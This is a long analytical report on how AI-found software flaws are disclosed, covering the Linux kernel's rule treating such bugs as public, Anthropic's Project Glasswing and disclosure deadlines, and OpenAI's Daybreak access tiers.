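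Tarreau thought this was "only 99.9% true." He had found bugs with such tools himself, and knew that the results depended a lot on how a person worked with the tool and even more on luck. He wanted an exception for finders who were fairly confident that nobody else had repeated their work, but he didn't know how to phrase it. Duplicate reports showed that most finders were wrong to believe they had done something exceptional.

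Peter Zijlstra, another kernel developer, suggested a simpler test. A finder could publish code that only crashes the kernel, but a bug that came with a full exploit would stay on the private list. Torvalds welcomed the idea because it didn't depend on finders' opinions of their own work.

On May 8, Kroah-Hartman wrote that he would "violently agree" with Torvalds, citing the many duplicate reports. He wanted general descriptions of bugs to go to public lists, but not full reproducers, which are the code or steps that trigger a bug. He approved Tarreau's final wording the next day.

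Under Tarreau's patch of May 9, anyone who used AI assistance to identify a bug "must treat it as public," even with "valid reasons to believe it is not." The stated reason is that such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day." Finders must not publish a reproducer, but they should mention that they have one, and maintainers can ask for it privately. The next paragraph of the text tells anyone unsure whether an issue qualifies as a security bug to report it privately. The text doesn't specify which instruction applies if AI found the bug.

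Torvalds's argument was about standard tools, but the written rule covers any AI assistance, including a model that only one company can use. Zijlstra's test would have kept such a model's most dangerous findings private, because a model that strong can often write the exploit too.

The rule also removes the short embargo on fixes for AI-found bugs. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, developers can hold back the fix for a secret bug for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, but they release fixes for publicly known bugs immediately.

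### The November revision

The rule has changed since May. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Torvalds merged a revised guide for Linux 7.4-rc5, a test version of the kernel. The guide still treats AI-found bugs as public but changes what the finder publishes.

| Version | What the finder of an AI-found bug makes public | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
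| Before May 2026 | Normally nothing, unless the bug is already public or trivial to find | The report and the reproducer |
| May 2026 | The report | The reproducer |
| November 2026 | The fix and its description, without exploit details | The report and the reproducer, which go to the maintainers with a pointer to the fix |

The earlier documentation made an exception for bugs that anyone could find with a widely available scanning tool, and the developers extended that exception to bugs found with AI.

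The revision matters because, under the May wording, the public, including attackers, could read about a flaw before anyone had a fix. In the CERT/CC model's terms, P came before F. Now a finder who follows the procedure publishes the flaw and its fix together. Attackers can still study the fix, and distributions still start work at the same time as attackers. The new text defends this by saying, "Keeping it private would protect nobody."

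That conclusion depends on four claims:

- Other people quickly find the bugs that AI finds.
- Attackers have similar tools and use them.
- Private handling takes up time that maintainers don't have.
- Open handling brings in more people to help.

### How often others find the same flaw

Estimates from before these tools existed were much lower. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, RAND Corporation, 2017) studied more than 200 secret exploits and estimated that after a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection. *Taking Stock* (Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, 2017) examined about 4,300 flaws in widely used software and estimated that at least two parties independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year. For Android, the figure was 13.9% within 60 days, or roughly 2% a week.

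Judging by the kernel's rougher numbers from 2026, a level of rediscovery that used to take about a year may now take days. On May 8, Tarreau wrote that the team had seen about one duplicate a day in the previous week. If it was still getting five to ten reports a day, a second person had found between 11% and 25% of the flaws. (With one duplicate among five reports, there are four different flaws, one of which two people found.) Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on oss-security, said duplicates arrived within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography for Red Hat's Linux distribution, reported duplicates during embargoes.

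This estimate could be too high or too low. The number of reports may have grown by May, which would lower the percentage. Some duplicates concerned bugs that developers had already fixed, so they don't show that anyone else knew about those bugs while they were still secret. But the count also leaves out everyone who found a bug and didn't report it, including attackers. Even at 25%, most of the flaws had only one known finder at that point, so "systematically" is too strong for what the team observed.

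Tarreau also tried the search himself, asking a model on his own computer to look for one class of bug in all of the kernel's networking code. The model found a bug that someone had recently published. He gave it no hint about where to look, although choosing the class must have narrowed the search.

Kroah-Hartman's second reason to expect rediscovery, that AI companies feed their models' output back into later models, is less convincing. Stanley (2026) passed on two objections from colleagues in the same discussion. Some business licenses promise that the model won't learn from a customer's data, and new data takes about six months to reach a public model, while Stanley's projects keep a flaw secret for 90 days at most. Duplicates that arrive on the same day more likely come from people using similar tools on the same code.

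### Flaws that only an unreleased model has found

Duplicate bug reports from public models show what those models can find, but they reveal little about a flaw that only a stronger model can find. Hardly anyone outside the company that has the stronger model could report such a flaw.

The best evidence on this comes from OpenAI. It cost about $1.2 million for one of the company's unreleased models to find and exploit 948 kernel flaws, each of which let an ordinary user take control of the machine (Kovacs (2026), *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*). People were already discussing a third of the flaws publicly, according to Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*.

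A third is a large overlap for a model that outsiders couldn't use. Some of it may result from the kernel's own rule, which had been sending AI-found bugs to public lists for months. There was no public sign that anyone else had found the other flaws, about 630 in all. Others may have known about some of these and kept quiet, but the kernel team's experience with duplicates doesn't show that they did. RAND also studied flaws that specialists had found and kept to themselves, so its low figure may be a better guide to these flaws than the 2026 duplicates, but only until other people get a model of similar strength.

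A lab can test whether public models can find the same flaw by running them on the code several times. If one does, the kernel's argument for treating the flaw as public applies. If none does, the lab has learned less, because another user might prompt the models better or have better luck.

### Whether attackers are searching too

Jacob Bachmeyer (2026), another participant on oss-security, argued for the rule. If a second honest researcher uses the same tool, the maintainers get a duplicate report, but if a criminal uses it, attacks begin while the maintainers are "carefully maintaining an embargo." The maintainers can't tell which has happened, so Bachmeyer would refuse embargoes for AI-found flaws and fix them in public as fast as possible.

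Attackers can get the tools. One of Stanley's colleagues objected that public AI services are slow and expensive, so only people with enough time and money can find flaws with them. That was reasonable in April, but OpenAI's model cost only about $1,280 to run for each flaw, including writing the exploit. Criminals can't use that model, but many could afford that price once a comparable one is on sale.

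Skill may be a bigger obstacle than money to finding bugs with AI. Corbet, who edits LWN, argued on social media that flaws found by language models aren't secret. One person replied that this was true of the easiest bugs, but that once those are gone, the tools produce little of value without careful guidance from someone who knows the project. Tarreau's remark about how much the user's work with the tool matters supports this view.

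By Garrity's count, there is also little evidence that attackers are exploiting the flaws AI finds. Tarreau guessed that criminals were "probably already playing with" them and might have been for months.

### What an embargo costs

There are reasons to expect that fixing a kernel bug in private takes longer, but nobody appears to have measured the delay. Several groups of kernel developers run automatic tests on each fix posted to their mailing lists, and an automated tool called Sashiko reviews it too. A fix submitted privately misses these checks and then goes to the public lists anyway (Rudra, 2026, *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*).

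Whether a delay matters more than secrecy depends on how likely it is that attackers already have the flaw. Suppose that the chance is *q*, that private handling delays the fix by *s* days, and that distributions need *d* days to turn a fix into an update. With open handling, everyone can attack for *d* days. With an embargo that includes the distributions, the update is ready when the flaw becomes public, so only attackers who already had the flaw can use it beforehand, for *s* + *d* days. Counting days on which somebody could attack, open handling is better when

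*q* × *s* > (1 − *q*) × *d*.

If distributions need four days to ship a fix and there is a one-in-five chance that attackers already know about the flaw, openness is better only if private handling would delay the fix by more than 16 days. If the chance is four in five, openness is better once the delay exceeds one day. The formula somewhat favors openness because it counts a day with one attacker the same as a day with thousands.

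It also depends on the embargo giving distributions a head start, and the kernel's process did not give them one for Copy Fail or Dirty Frag. Without a head start, the delay harms users and brings them little benefit, so the kernel project had less to lose by giving up secrecy than a project like Xen, which warns companies in advance.

Coordinating an embargo also delays work on other bugs, because it takes up time that maintainers could spend on the next report. Treating AI-found bugs as public removes some of this work for each bug, but it doesn't reduce the number of bugs. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes maintainers who are "completely overwhelmed." A lab can also reduce the load by spacing out its reports, as Anthropic does, which doesn't require publishing anything.

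### How overload breaks embargoes

Stanley's experience as a vulnerability coordinator points to a problem that the kernel developers didn't stress. His colleagues were trying to handle so many reports in private that they made more mistakes, some of which ended embargoes before fixes were ready or before distributions had enough warning. Even if the chance of a mistake in each case stays the same, the number of mistakes rises with the number of cases. For example, a team that makes a mistake in 1% of its cases would make one or two a year if it received three reports a week, and about 18 to 37 a year if it received the kernel's five to ten a day.

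Developers had also begun pasting embargoed reports into public AI services to get through the work faster. Many relied on these services so heavily that they resisted being told to stop. The license terms may keep a report from being used to train a future model, but the company that runs the service still receives a report that the finder never agreed to share with it. Overworked recipients leak reports by accident in these ways, so choosing trustworthy recipients doesn't prevent such leaks.

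Open handling avoids these leaks because there is no secret to keep, and Stanley expected it to bring help from more of the community. The kernel documentation similarly says that a small closed group is more likely to overlook legitimate uses of the code and can do less testing. The kernel's record doesn't clearly support this argument, since public review of the Dirty Frag fix didn't prevent Fragnesia.

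### The case against publishing early

Joshua Peisach, who joined the kernel discussion on May 8, accepted that anyone could in theory find an AI-found bug. But the same is true of every bug in open-source code, and people still have to look. He argued that publishing the bug draws a broad audience's attention to something that few people, if any, knew about. This is Bostrom's attention hazard, and it could apply to many of the flaws reported to the kernel, since most had no known second finder.

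Tarreau answered that attackers no longer need the pointer. He thought it more important to keep reproducers private, which slows down "script kiddies," people who run other people's exploits. He thinks they do the most damage. Keeping reproducers private still helps, but less and less, because a fix can be enough to build an exploit, as SiCk and Anthropic's N-day study showed.

Distributions lose the most under the rule, because they can no longer get even a few days' private notice of an AI-found bug. Debian's corsac had asked for such notice after Copy Fail. But distributions don't all see it the same way, since a report of duplicates by Red Hat's Lang became one of the main arguments against embargoes.

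A public report can do more harm to a small project than to the kernel. An attacker can start at once, while the only maintainer may be on vacation and there aren't many other developers to help. A participant writing as ROI AI, from a company's sales address, argued on oss-security that public reports put time pressure on such teams and "enable attackers." Bachmeyer suspected that a machine had written the messages to promote a product, but the argument is sound whoever made it. In the same discussion, Lucas Holt asked people who publish reports to have their AI write a possible patch too, so that they don't leave all the work to someone else. The kernel's November procedure comes close to what Holt asked for.

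Another reply to Corbet favored keeping a flaw private long enough for maintainers to look for similar ones. Kim went looking for Dirty Frag after seeing Copy Fail, which supports this view. But keeping Copy Fail private for a few more weeks would have helped only if someone had used that time to search for similar flaws.

### Who has followed

On May 20, Alan Coopersmith (2026) of Oracle listed the developers of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, three programs that look up internet addresses, among maintainers who "seem to agree" with Stanley. Stanley decided to keep reminding his colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes, but he did not adopt the kernel's rule.

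Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, sped up its stable updates to one every two weeks because AI was finding so many Linux bugs, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). Faster updates help whether or not a flaw was ever secret, but two weeks is a long time to wait if the fix has been public from the start.

The Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel's development, is taking the opposite approach with a wide range of companies. Their project, Akrites, coordinates finding, fixing and disclosing flaws in one confidential place, and keeps the flaws secret until the fixes are in use. Corbet doubted that this could work for flaws that language models find, and warned that it "might well just slow down the process of getting fixes out." He is probably right about the easy bugs that many people are finding at once. The case for Akrites is stronger for flaws that only the best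 models can find, provided it also warns the distributions and device makers that the kernel's process leaves out.

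## Anthropic's Project Glasswing: sharing with chosen partners

When Anthropic began Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, it did not sell its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. It gave access to about 50 organizations so that they could search their own code and shared open-source code for flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The kernel developers, by contrast, assumed that anyone could buy the tools that find flaws.

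Intel and Microsoft had told chosen companies about particular flaws, which left many recipients holding the same secret. Glasswing partners instead get an AI model for finding flaws, and each learns mostly about its own software. If one partner leaks, attackers learn only what that partner found. But someone who got hold of the model could search anyone's code for flaws.

### How Anthropic chose the members

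Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 launch partners. They were Apple, the Linux Foundation, the bank JPMorganChase, the network equipment maker Cisco, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 unnamed organizations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

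In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. It chose organizations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* reports that Anthropic did not name the new partners or their countries. The Financial Times reported that the partners included NATO and ENISA, the agency that runs the EU's platform for reporting exploited flaws (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026)).

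Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access, but the June announcement didn't list them. The rules became clearer in October, when Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger program for vetted security workers and moved existing members into its most restricted tier, Specialized Access. Under the current rules, in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an organization applying for that tier must attest that it:

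- uses login methods that resist phishing
- replaces the keys its programs use to reach the model at least every seven days
- controls and protects the devices its staff use
- restricts outgoing network traffic
- runs background checks

Anthropic reviews every application for this tier together with the US government and allows up to 25 users per organization. If all of the roughly 200 Glasswing members had 25 users each, about 5,000 people could use the model with its fewest restrictions. The security checks also rely partly on what applicants say about themselves.

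### Large totals and a few patched examples

At the launch, Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described only three cases, all already patched: a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, and a chain of flaws in the Linux kernel that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. For many others, it published hash commitments and promised to release the details once the flaws were fixed.

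The next update, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), appeared on May 22. By then Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Most partners had found hundreds each, but Anthropic gave figures for only a few. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's delivery network, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150.

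Anthropic wrote that it couldn't yet fully describe its partners' findings "without putting end users at risk." It planned to publish much more once most users had the patches.

Outsiders can't check the partners' total, but Anthropic gave more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 flaws there and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 were real flaws, but that only 1,094 were high or critical. In about three of every eight findings checked, the flaw either wasn't real or was less severe than the model had rated it.

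The totals have since grown much larger. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic based that figure on a survey of a limited number of partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The higher estimate is an extrapolation by the company that sells the model, and neither figure measures how many flaws the partners have fixed. Two days after Reuters' report, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk."

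### What the announcements could tell an attacker

A total such as 10,000 doesn't identify any particular flaw. It averages about 200 serious flaws for each of 50 partners, and an attacker could infer that many were still unfixed in May. But attackers would already have assumed most of this, as with Google's notices about Windows. The totals probably revealed more about the method, because anyone deciding whether to invest in AI for finding flaws learned that it works very well.

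Attackers could learn a little more from the partners' names. They could infer that Cisco or Broadcom would soon ship many fixes, and prepare to study them. They could also infer that each named partner now kept a list of its own unfixed flaws, which would be worth stealing. The launch partners were already obvious targets, but naming a smaller company could attract attention it wouldn't otherwise get, which is a good reason for Anthropic not to name the June members.

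An unusually large patch release is more useful to attackers because it gives them more patches to study. Anthropic reported that Palo Alto Networks' latest release had over five times as many patches as usual. An attacker could infer that the company was searching intensively for flaws and had more fixes coming. Customers also have more changes to test, so they may take longer to install the release.

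Glasswing did not cause every large release. As a sign of faster patching, Anthropic quoted Microsoft's forecast that its releases would "continue trending larger for some time." But Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday*, which contains the forecast, says the growth was "not driven by any one model or any one change." Reports to Microsoft had been increasing for several years, and more outside researchers were taking part. An attacker therefore can't tell from the size of a release which patches came from Mythos Preview, but doesn't need to, because a patch reveals the same flaw whoever found it.

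There is no public evidence that an attacker has used a Glasswing total, a partner's name or the size of a release to find a flaw. According to DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026), by November VulnCheck had tracked 442 publicly cataloged flaws credited to Anthropic's researchers and knew of attacks on two. This is reassuring, but these figures exclude flaws that partners found in their own products and attacks that nobody noticed.

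### Who wanted the findings kept secret

Partners could share what they learned with each other from the start, but their agreements with Anthropic restricted what they could tell outsiders. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the partners had asked for these restrictions because they wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and worried that attackers would target them (Babu (2026), in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*).

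These concerns are reasonable for a partner's own systems. A bank wouldn't want other companies to discuss a flaw in its payment system before the bank had fixed it. The restrictions make less sense for software that many organizations use. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, gave the example of a large hospital or utility that finds a flaw and can't warn smaller organizations that rely on similar software. His office published his letter to Anthropic in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026).

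Gottheimer wrote that Anthropic required members to sign a nondisclosure agreement that prevented "any information sharing with other organizations" about critical flaws. Anthropic replied that there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA," but agreed that the contracts included confidentiality protections. Those protections may differ little from an NDA in practice. Without seeing the contracts, outsiders can't tell whether the terms included exceptions, such as letting a partner report a flaw to the maintainer of an open-source library.

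In the week of May 11, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally reveal their membership and share findings, advice, tools and code. They may now share these with other companies' security teams, industry groups, regulators, other government agencies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public.

Gottheimer's office presented the change as a response to his letter. But Quartz reports that he sent the letter on May 18, after Anthropic had begun notifying partners. Others had also been pressing for the change, so his letter was at most part of the pressure.

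The new terms allow partners to warn others but don't require it. A partner that finds a flaw in a shared product can still choose not to tell anyone outside the programme, perhaps because it fears blame or doesn't want to help a competitor. Partners that do share must follow responsible-disclosure norms. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, these include allowing reasonable time for a patch and limiting details that would help an attacker.

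These norms leave a lot to judgment. Suppose a utility finds a flaw in a control system that 300 smaller utilities also use. It must tell the manufacturer first, because only the manufacturer can write the fix. It must then decide whether to tell the other utilities before the patch is ready and, if so, how much. If it tells them all, more organizations will know about the flaw than belong to Glasswing, and Anthropic may not know who they are. Before May, Anthropic's contracts limited the risk of a leak by keeping such information from the smaller utilities.

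### From large banks to small ones

A finding can reach people who don't have access to the model, as happened in banking. On the day Glasswing began, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell privately briefed the heads of five of the most important US banks on Mythos Preview (Yale Journal on Regulation, *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*). JPMorgan was the only bank Anthropic had named as a partner. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley soon confirmed that they had access too, and people familiar with the matter said Bank of America and Citigroup also had it (Sims, Azhar and Bautzer, *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*).

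By mid-May, the banks with access were urgently fixing software flaws. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) cites sources who described hundreds to thousands of low- or moderate-severity flaws, which the model was very good at combining into a dangerous attack. Banks were patching in days what had sometimes taken weeks, and some expected to take systems offline more often.

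The sources also said the large banks were passing information to smaller ones, which couldn't afford the model or lacked the computing power to use it. At the time, Mythos Preview cost five times as much as Anthropic's best public model. Reuters published their account on May 12, the same week Anthropic was loosening its terms, so it is unclear whether the banks had started sharing earlier under some exception.

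Nobody has published one of these warnings, but a useful one might not need much detail. A small bank usually can't repair the software it buys, but if a large bank tells it to stop using an outdated product, it can do so without knowing where the flaws are. According to Reuters' sources, the findings were leading large banks to replace software near the end of its support, and advice to do the same would also help a small bank. But an attacker who saw the warning would know which product to search for flaws, and small banks would probably take longest to replace it.

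Regulators were another channel. In May the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, paused some cybersecurity examinations of the largest banks. The Star's *Wall Street watchdogs pause some cyber exams after Mythos shock* (2026) reports that the regulators wanted to give banks time to strengthen their systems while banks and regulators tested the new models. Anthropic was also preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board, a group of financial authorities from many countries, on flaws in financial systems.

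A regulator can warn competing banks, so small banks don't have to depend on a rival's goodwill. But the regulator also collects many banks' secrets in one place. In 2025, after hackers broke into the email of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, some banks limited what they sent to the agency. According to InvestmentNews' *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach*, bank officials feared that the stolen messages included the results of security examinations. A list of flaws that Mythos Preview had found would be far more useful to an attacker than those results.

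In July the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that collects reports of flaws from several industries, coordinates efforts to check them and helps get patches installed (Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026)). It could give small banks a more dependable source of warnings, but companies don't have to take part. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the main legal protections for sharing such information were authorized only through September 30, 2026. There are no public figures on how many small banks received a warning through any of these channels, or how early the warnings came.

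### Does the circle favor large companies?

Banks left out of Glasswing asked in April whether JPMorgan had received an unfair advantage. European banks had particular reason to ask, since senior sources there knew of no European financial institution with access. The Next Web reported a broader complaint, which the May change didn't resolve because members still saw the findings first and everyone else depended on what members chose to share.

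Selecting members by how many people an attack would affect favors large organizations. This is easy to defend for companies such as Microsoft and groups such as the Linux Foundation, because a repair to Windows or Linux protects millions of small businesses once they install it. It is harder to defend for a bank, because fixing its own systems doesn't protect another bank's customers. Small organizations gain nothing from Glasswing if no member writes the software they use or searches it for flaws. Admitting water and power companies in June probably reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

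Anthropic's argument that early details would put users at risk is a good reason not to publish all the findings. Only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers by May 22 had patches, and the studies of N-days show how quickly attackers can use details. But Gottheimer had instead asked that members be free to warn trusted organizations privately after vetting them. Anthropic accepted that request within six weeks of the launch, which suggests it didn't consider the original secrecy essential to protecting users.

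Anthropic had a different reason for limiting access to the model. In May it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Some people outside the partner group accepted the limits. Christian Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank, said that everyone was trying to get access but that "it's right that access is limited for now."

### Unauthorized users on the first day

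The best-documented failure involved the model, not the findings. A small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report described by SiliconANGLE (2026). Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group used information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a startup that helps train AI, to guess where to find the model.

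The group had reportedly used the model regularly for two weeks, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through one of its vendors' systems. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a Glasswing partner was responsible or that the group saw any partner's findings.

The incident is still serious. Careful vetting of 50 organizations doesn't help if a contractor's employee can get in another way, and Anthropic apparently didn't notice for some time, since the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story. An intruder with access to the model could also keep finding new flaws, whereas a stolen list would be useful only until the flaws on it were fixed.

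There appears to be no public report of a partner leaking a flaw it found through Glasswing. That is weak evidence of good security because, as with Microsoft's early-warning program, a leak that attackers use in secret may never be discovered.

### From a closed circle to open applications

Anthropic began to release similar models more widely over the summer. Claude Fable 5 made the underlying model broadly available but blocked cybersecurity work that could help attackers as well as defenders. In August the company let business customers use the less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, to scan code they own (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)). These customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't give the model other instructions, such as to write an exploit. Anthropic also began working with security companies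 to build the model into their products in the same way.

In October, Anthropic then opened direct access to anyone who qualifies for one of three tiers, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). An independent researcher or volunteer maintainer can apply for the lowest tier with a government ID, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. In November, the company put Fable 5.2 on all its paid plans and kept Mythos 5.2 for vetted users, according to Linford's *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (2026).

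Small organizations now have much less reason to wait for a large one to warn them. A regional bank can search its own code for flaws, although it still needs staff who can check the results and install the fixes. It can't rewrite a supplier's product, so private warnings remain useful.

Wider access also makes it harder to keep the original findings secret. Very few people could have repeated a partner's search with the same model in April, but many more could by December. In June, Anthropic also expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. The longer a flaw that a partner found in April goes unfixed, the more likely it is that someone else has found it too.

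### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI stated a broader aim from the start. Nine days after Glasswing began, it wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that advanced abilities should reach defenders broadly, with more access for those who have earned more trust. Its program is now called Daybreak. Both companies admit users by tier.

| Tier | Who may apply | Main permitted work |
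|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organizations and individuals | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organizations, up to 75 users each | Authorized test attacks and writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organizations, up to 25 users each | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | Responding to attacks, reviewing code, checking patches |
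| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Authorized test attacks and writing exploits |

OpenAI requires individuals to verify their identity and use a physical security key. Daybreak Red organizations get models built for cybersecurity, but need separate approval for the newest, GPT-6 Cyber.

Daybreak members may not resell their access to the models or extend it to customers or other outsiders, but this rule does not cover the flaws that members find with the models. OpenAI's public overview does not ban sharing findings, though individual contracts might. In May, Gottheimer asked OpenAI to make sure that members could warn others.

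Security companies can pass some of the benefit on to customers who don't have access. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, Cloudflare uses OpenAI's models to identify the most urgent flaws and propose patches. Anthropic similarly lets approved security firms use its models on a customer's behalf, as long as the customer sees only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed.

Cost also kept small banks from using Mythos Preview. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support, which it wants defenders to use within six months. Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, reports that defenders with few resources get priority.

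## Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules for reporting flaws their models find

The members of Glasswing and Daybreak mostly search their own code for flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI also search software that other people maintain, and each has published rules for reporting what it finds. Anthropic sets deadlines, keeps a public record of its reports and will shorten most of the deadlines in January 2027. OpenAI doesn't commit to any deadline.

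### Anthropic's deadlines

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that the company finds in open-source software, and in closed software that it has permission to test. Anthropic first reports a flaw privately to the vendor or maintainer, labels the report as the work of AI, and suggests a fix where it can. A countdown then starts, and when it ends Anthropic aims to publish the flaw even if nobody has fixed it.

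That deadline has been 90 days for most flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives the new deadlines. It appeared on November 16, three days after Project Zero announced its own shorter deadlines.

| Step | Flaws reported before January 1, 2027 | Flaws reported from that date |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a critical or high-severity flaw | After 90 days | After 30 days |
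| Publish any other flaw | After 90 days | After 45 days |
| Publish a flaw that attackers are using | After 7 days | After 7 days |
| Call in an outside coordinator if nobody replies | After 30 days | After 15 days |
| Publish full technical details once a patch is out | 45 days later | 30 days later |

A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, or for seven more if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for flaws that nobody can repair quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure or in the standard for an internet protocol. The policy also allows other exceptions, including for any "compelling security-related reason."

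From January, maintainers get 30 days for flaws rated critical or high and 45 days for those rated medium. If Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about the rating, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's, so a maintainer who rates a flaw medium when Anthropic rated it high gains 15 days. The model's own ratings are fairly reliable at separating flaws above the line between high and medium from those below it. On Anthropic's dashboard, the model and outside security firms had both rated 1,868 findings, and they placed only 95 of them (about 5%) on different sides of that line. The model does overuse its critical rating, since the firms agreed with it on only 170 of the 302 flaws it called critical, but critical and high flaws get the same deadline.

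Anthropic says it made the change because the 90-day rule was based on the assumption that people would write the fixes and that nobody else would find the same flaw in the meantime. Models can now help with fixes, and different models are increasingly likely to find the same flaw. Anthropic says such rediscovery is becoming more common but doesn't give a rate.

Google is also moving to 30 days, but not until January 2028, whereas Anthropic gave maintainers about six weeks' notice. Project Zero has dropped its extra wait after a patch, but Anthropic still waits 30 days. This slows down attackers who can't build an exploit from the patch, although in Anthropic's own N-day study a model built one within hours.

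### One flaw under both schedules

Suppose the flaw in the invented image library is high-severity, and Anthropic reports it to the volunteer maintainer on day 0.

| What happens next | Reported in December 2026 | Reported in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch on day 20 | Full details on day 65 | Full details on day 50 |
| Patch on day 60 | Full details on day 105 | Flaw public on day 30, or day 44 with an extension |
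| Maintainer never replies | Coordinator on day 30, public on day 90 | Coordinator on day 15, public on day 30 |
| Attackers are using the flaw | Public on day 7, or day 14 with an extension | The same |

Little changes when the maintainer is quick. The printer maker has 30 days instead of 45 to build new firmware before the full details come out, but a capable attacker could start working from the patch on day 20 under either schedule.

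In December, a slow maintainer's patch would come out well before anyone published the flaw. In January, the public would learn of the flaw before a fix was ready (P before F in the CERT/CC model), and users would go without a patch for 30 days, or 16 with the extension.

People who use a library whose maintainer doesn't respond lose the most, because a coordinator such as CERT/CC will now have 15 days to find someone who can repair it, instead of 60.

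### Patterns that affect many projects

Sometimes a model finds the same mistake in many places. Suppose 40 image libraries are based on the same decades-old sample code and all mishandle the same kind of damaged file. If Anthropic gave each library a separate report and deadline, the first report to become public would show attackers how to attack the other 39 libraries. Microsoft and Linux developers faced a version of this problem with Meltdown, when one company's fix could expose another's customers.

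For such cases, Anthropic aims to warn everyone affected before it publishes, and to help each maintainer prepare a response. This is sensible, but the policy sets no time limit, so the slowest of the 40 maintainers could delay publication for everyone. Anthropic also promises to give maintainers what they need to respond, but not to wait until they have all finished. Finally, the policy sets no common date for releasing patches, so any maintainer could reveal the pattern by fixing their library in public. If each of the 40 independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is about 33%.

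This is also the only part of the policy that provides for warning affected parties in general. Ordinarily, Anthropic tells the maintainer of the image library and, if necessary, a coordinator. The Linux distributions, the phone maker and the bank learn of the flaw from the maintainer or when it becomes public.

### A ledger of fingerprints

Anthropic lists hash commitments in a public ledger to show how many flaws it has found, and when, without showing attackers where they are. Each commitment is a SHA-3-512 hash, made with a standard public formula that turns any document into a string of 128 characters. Changing a single comma in the document changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string.

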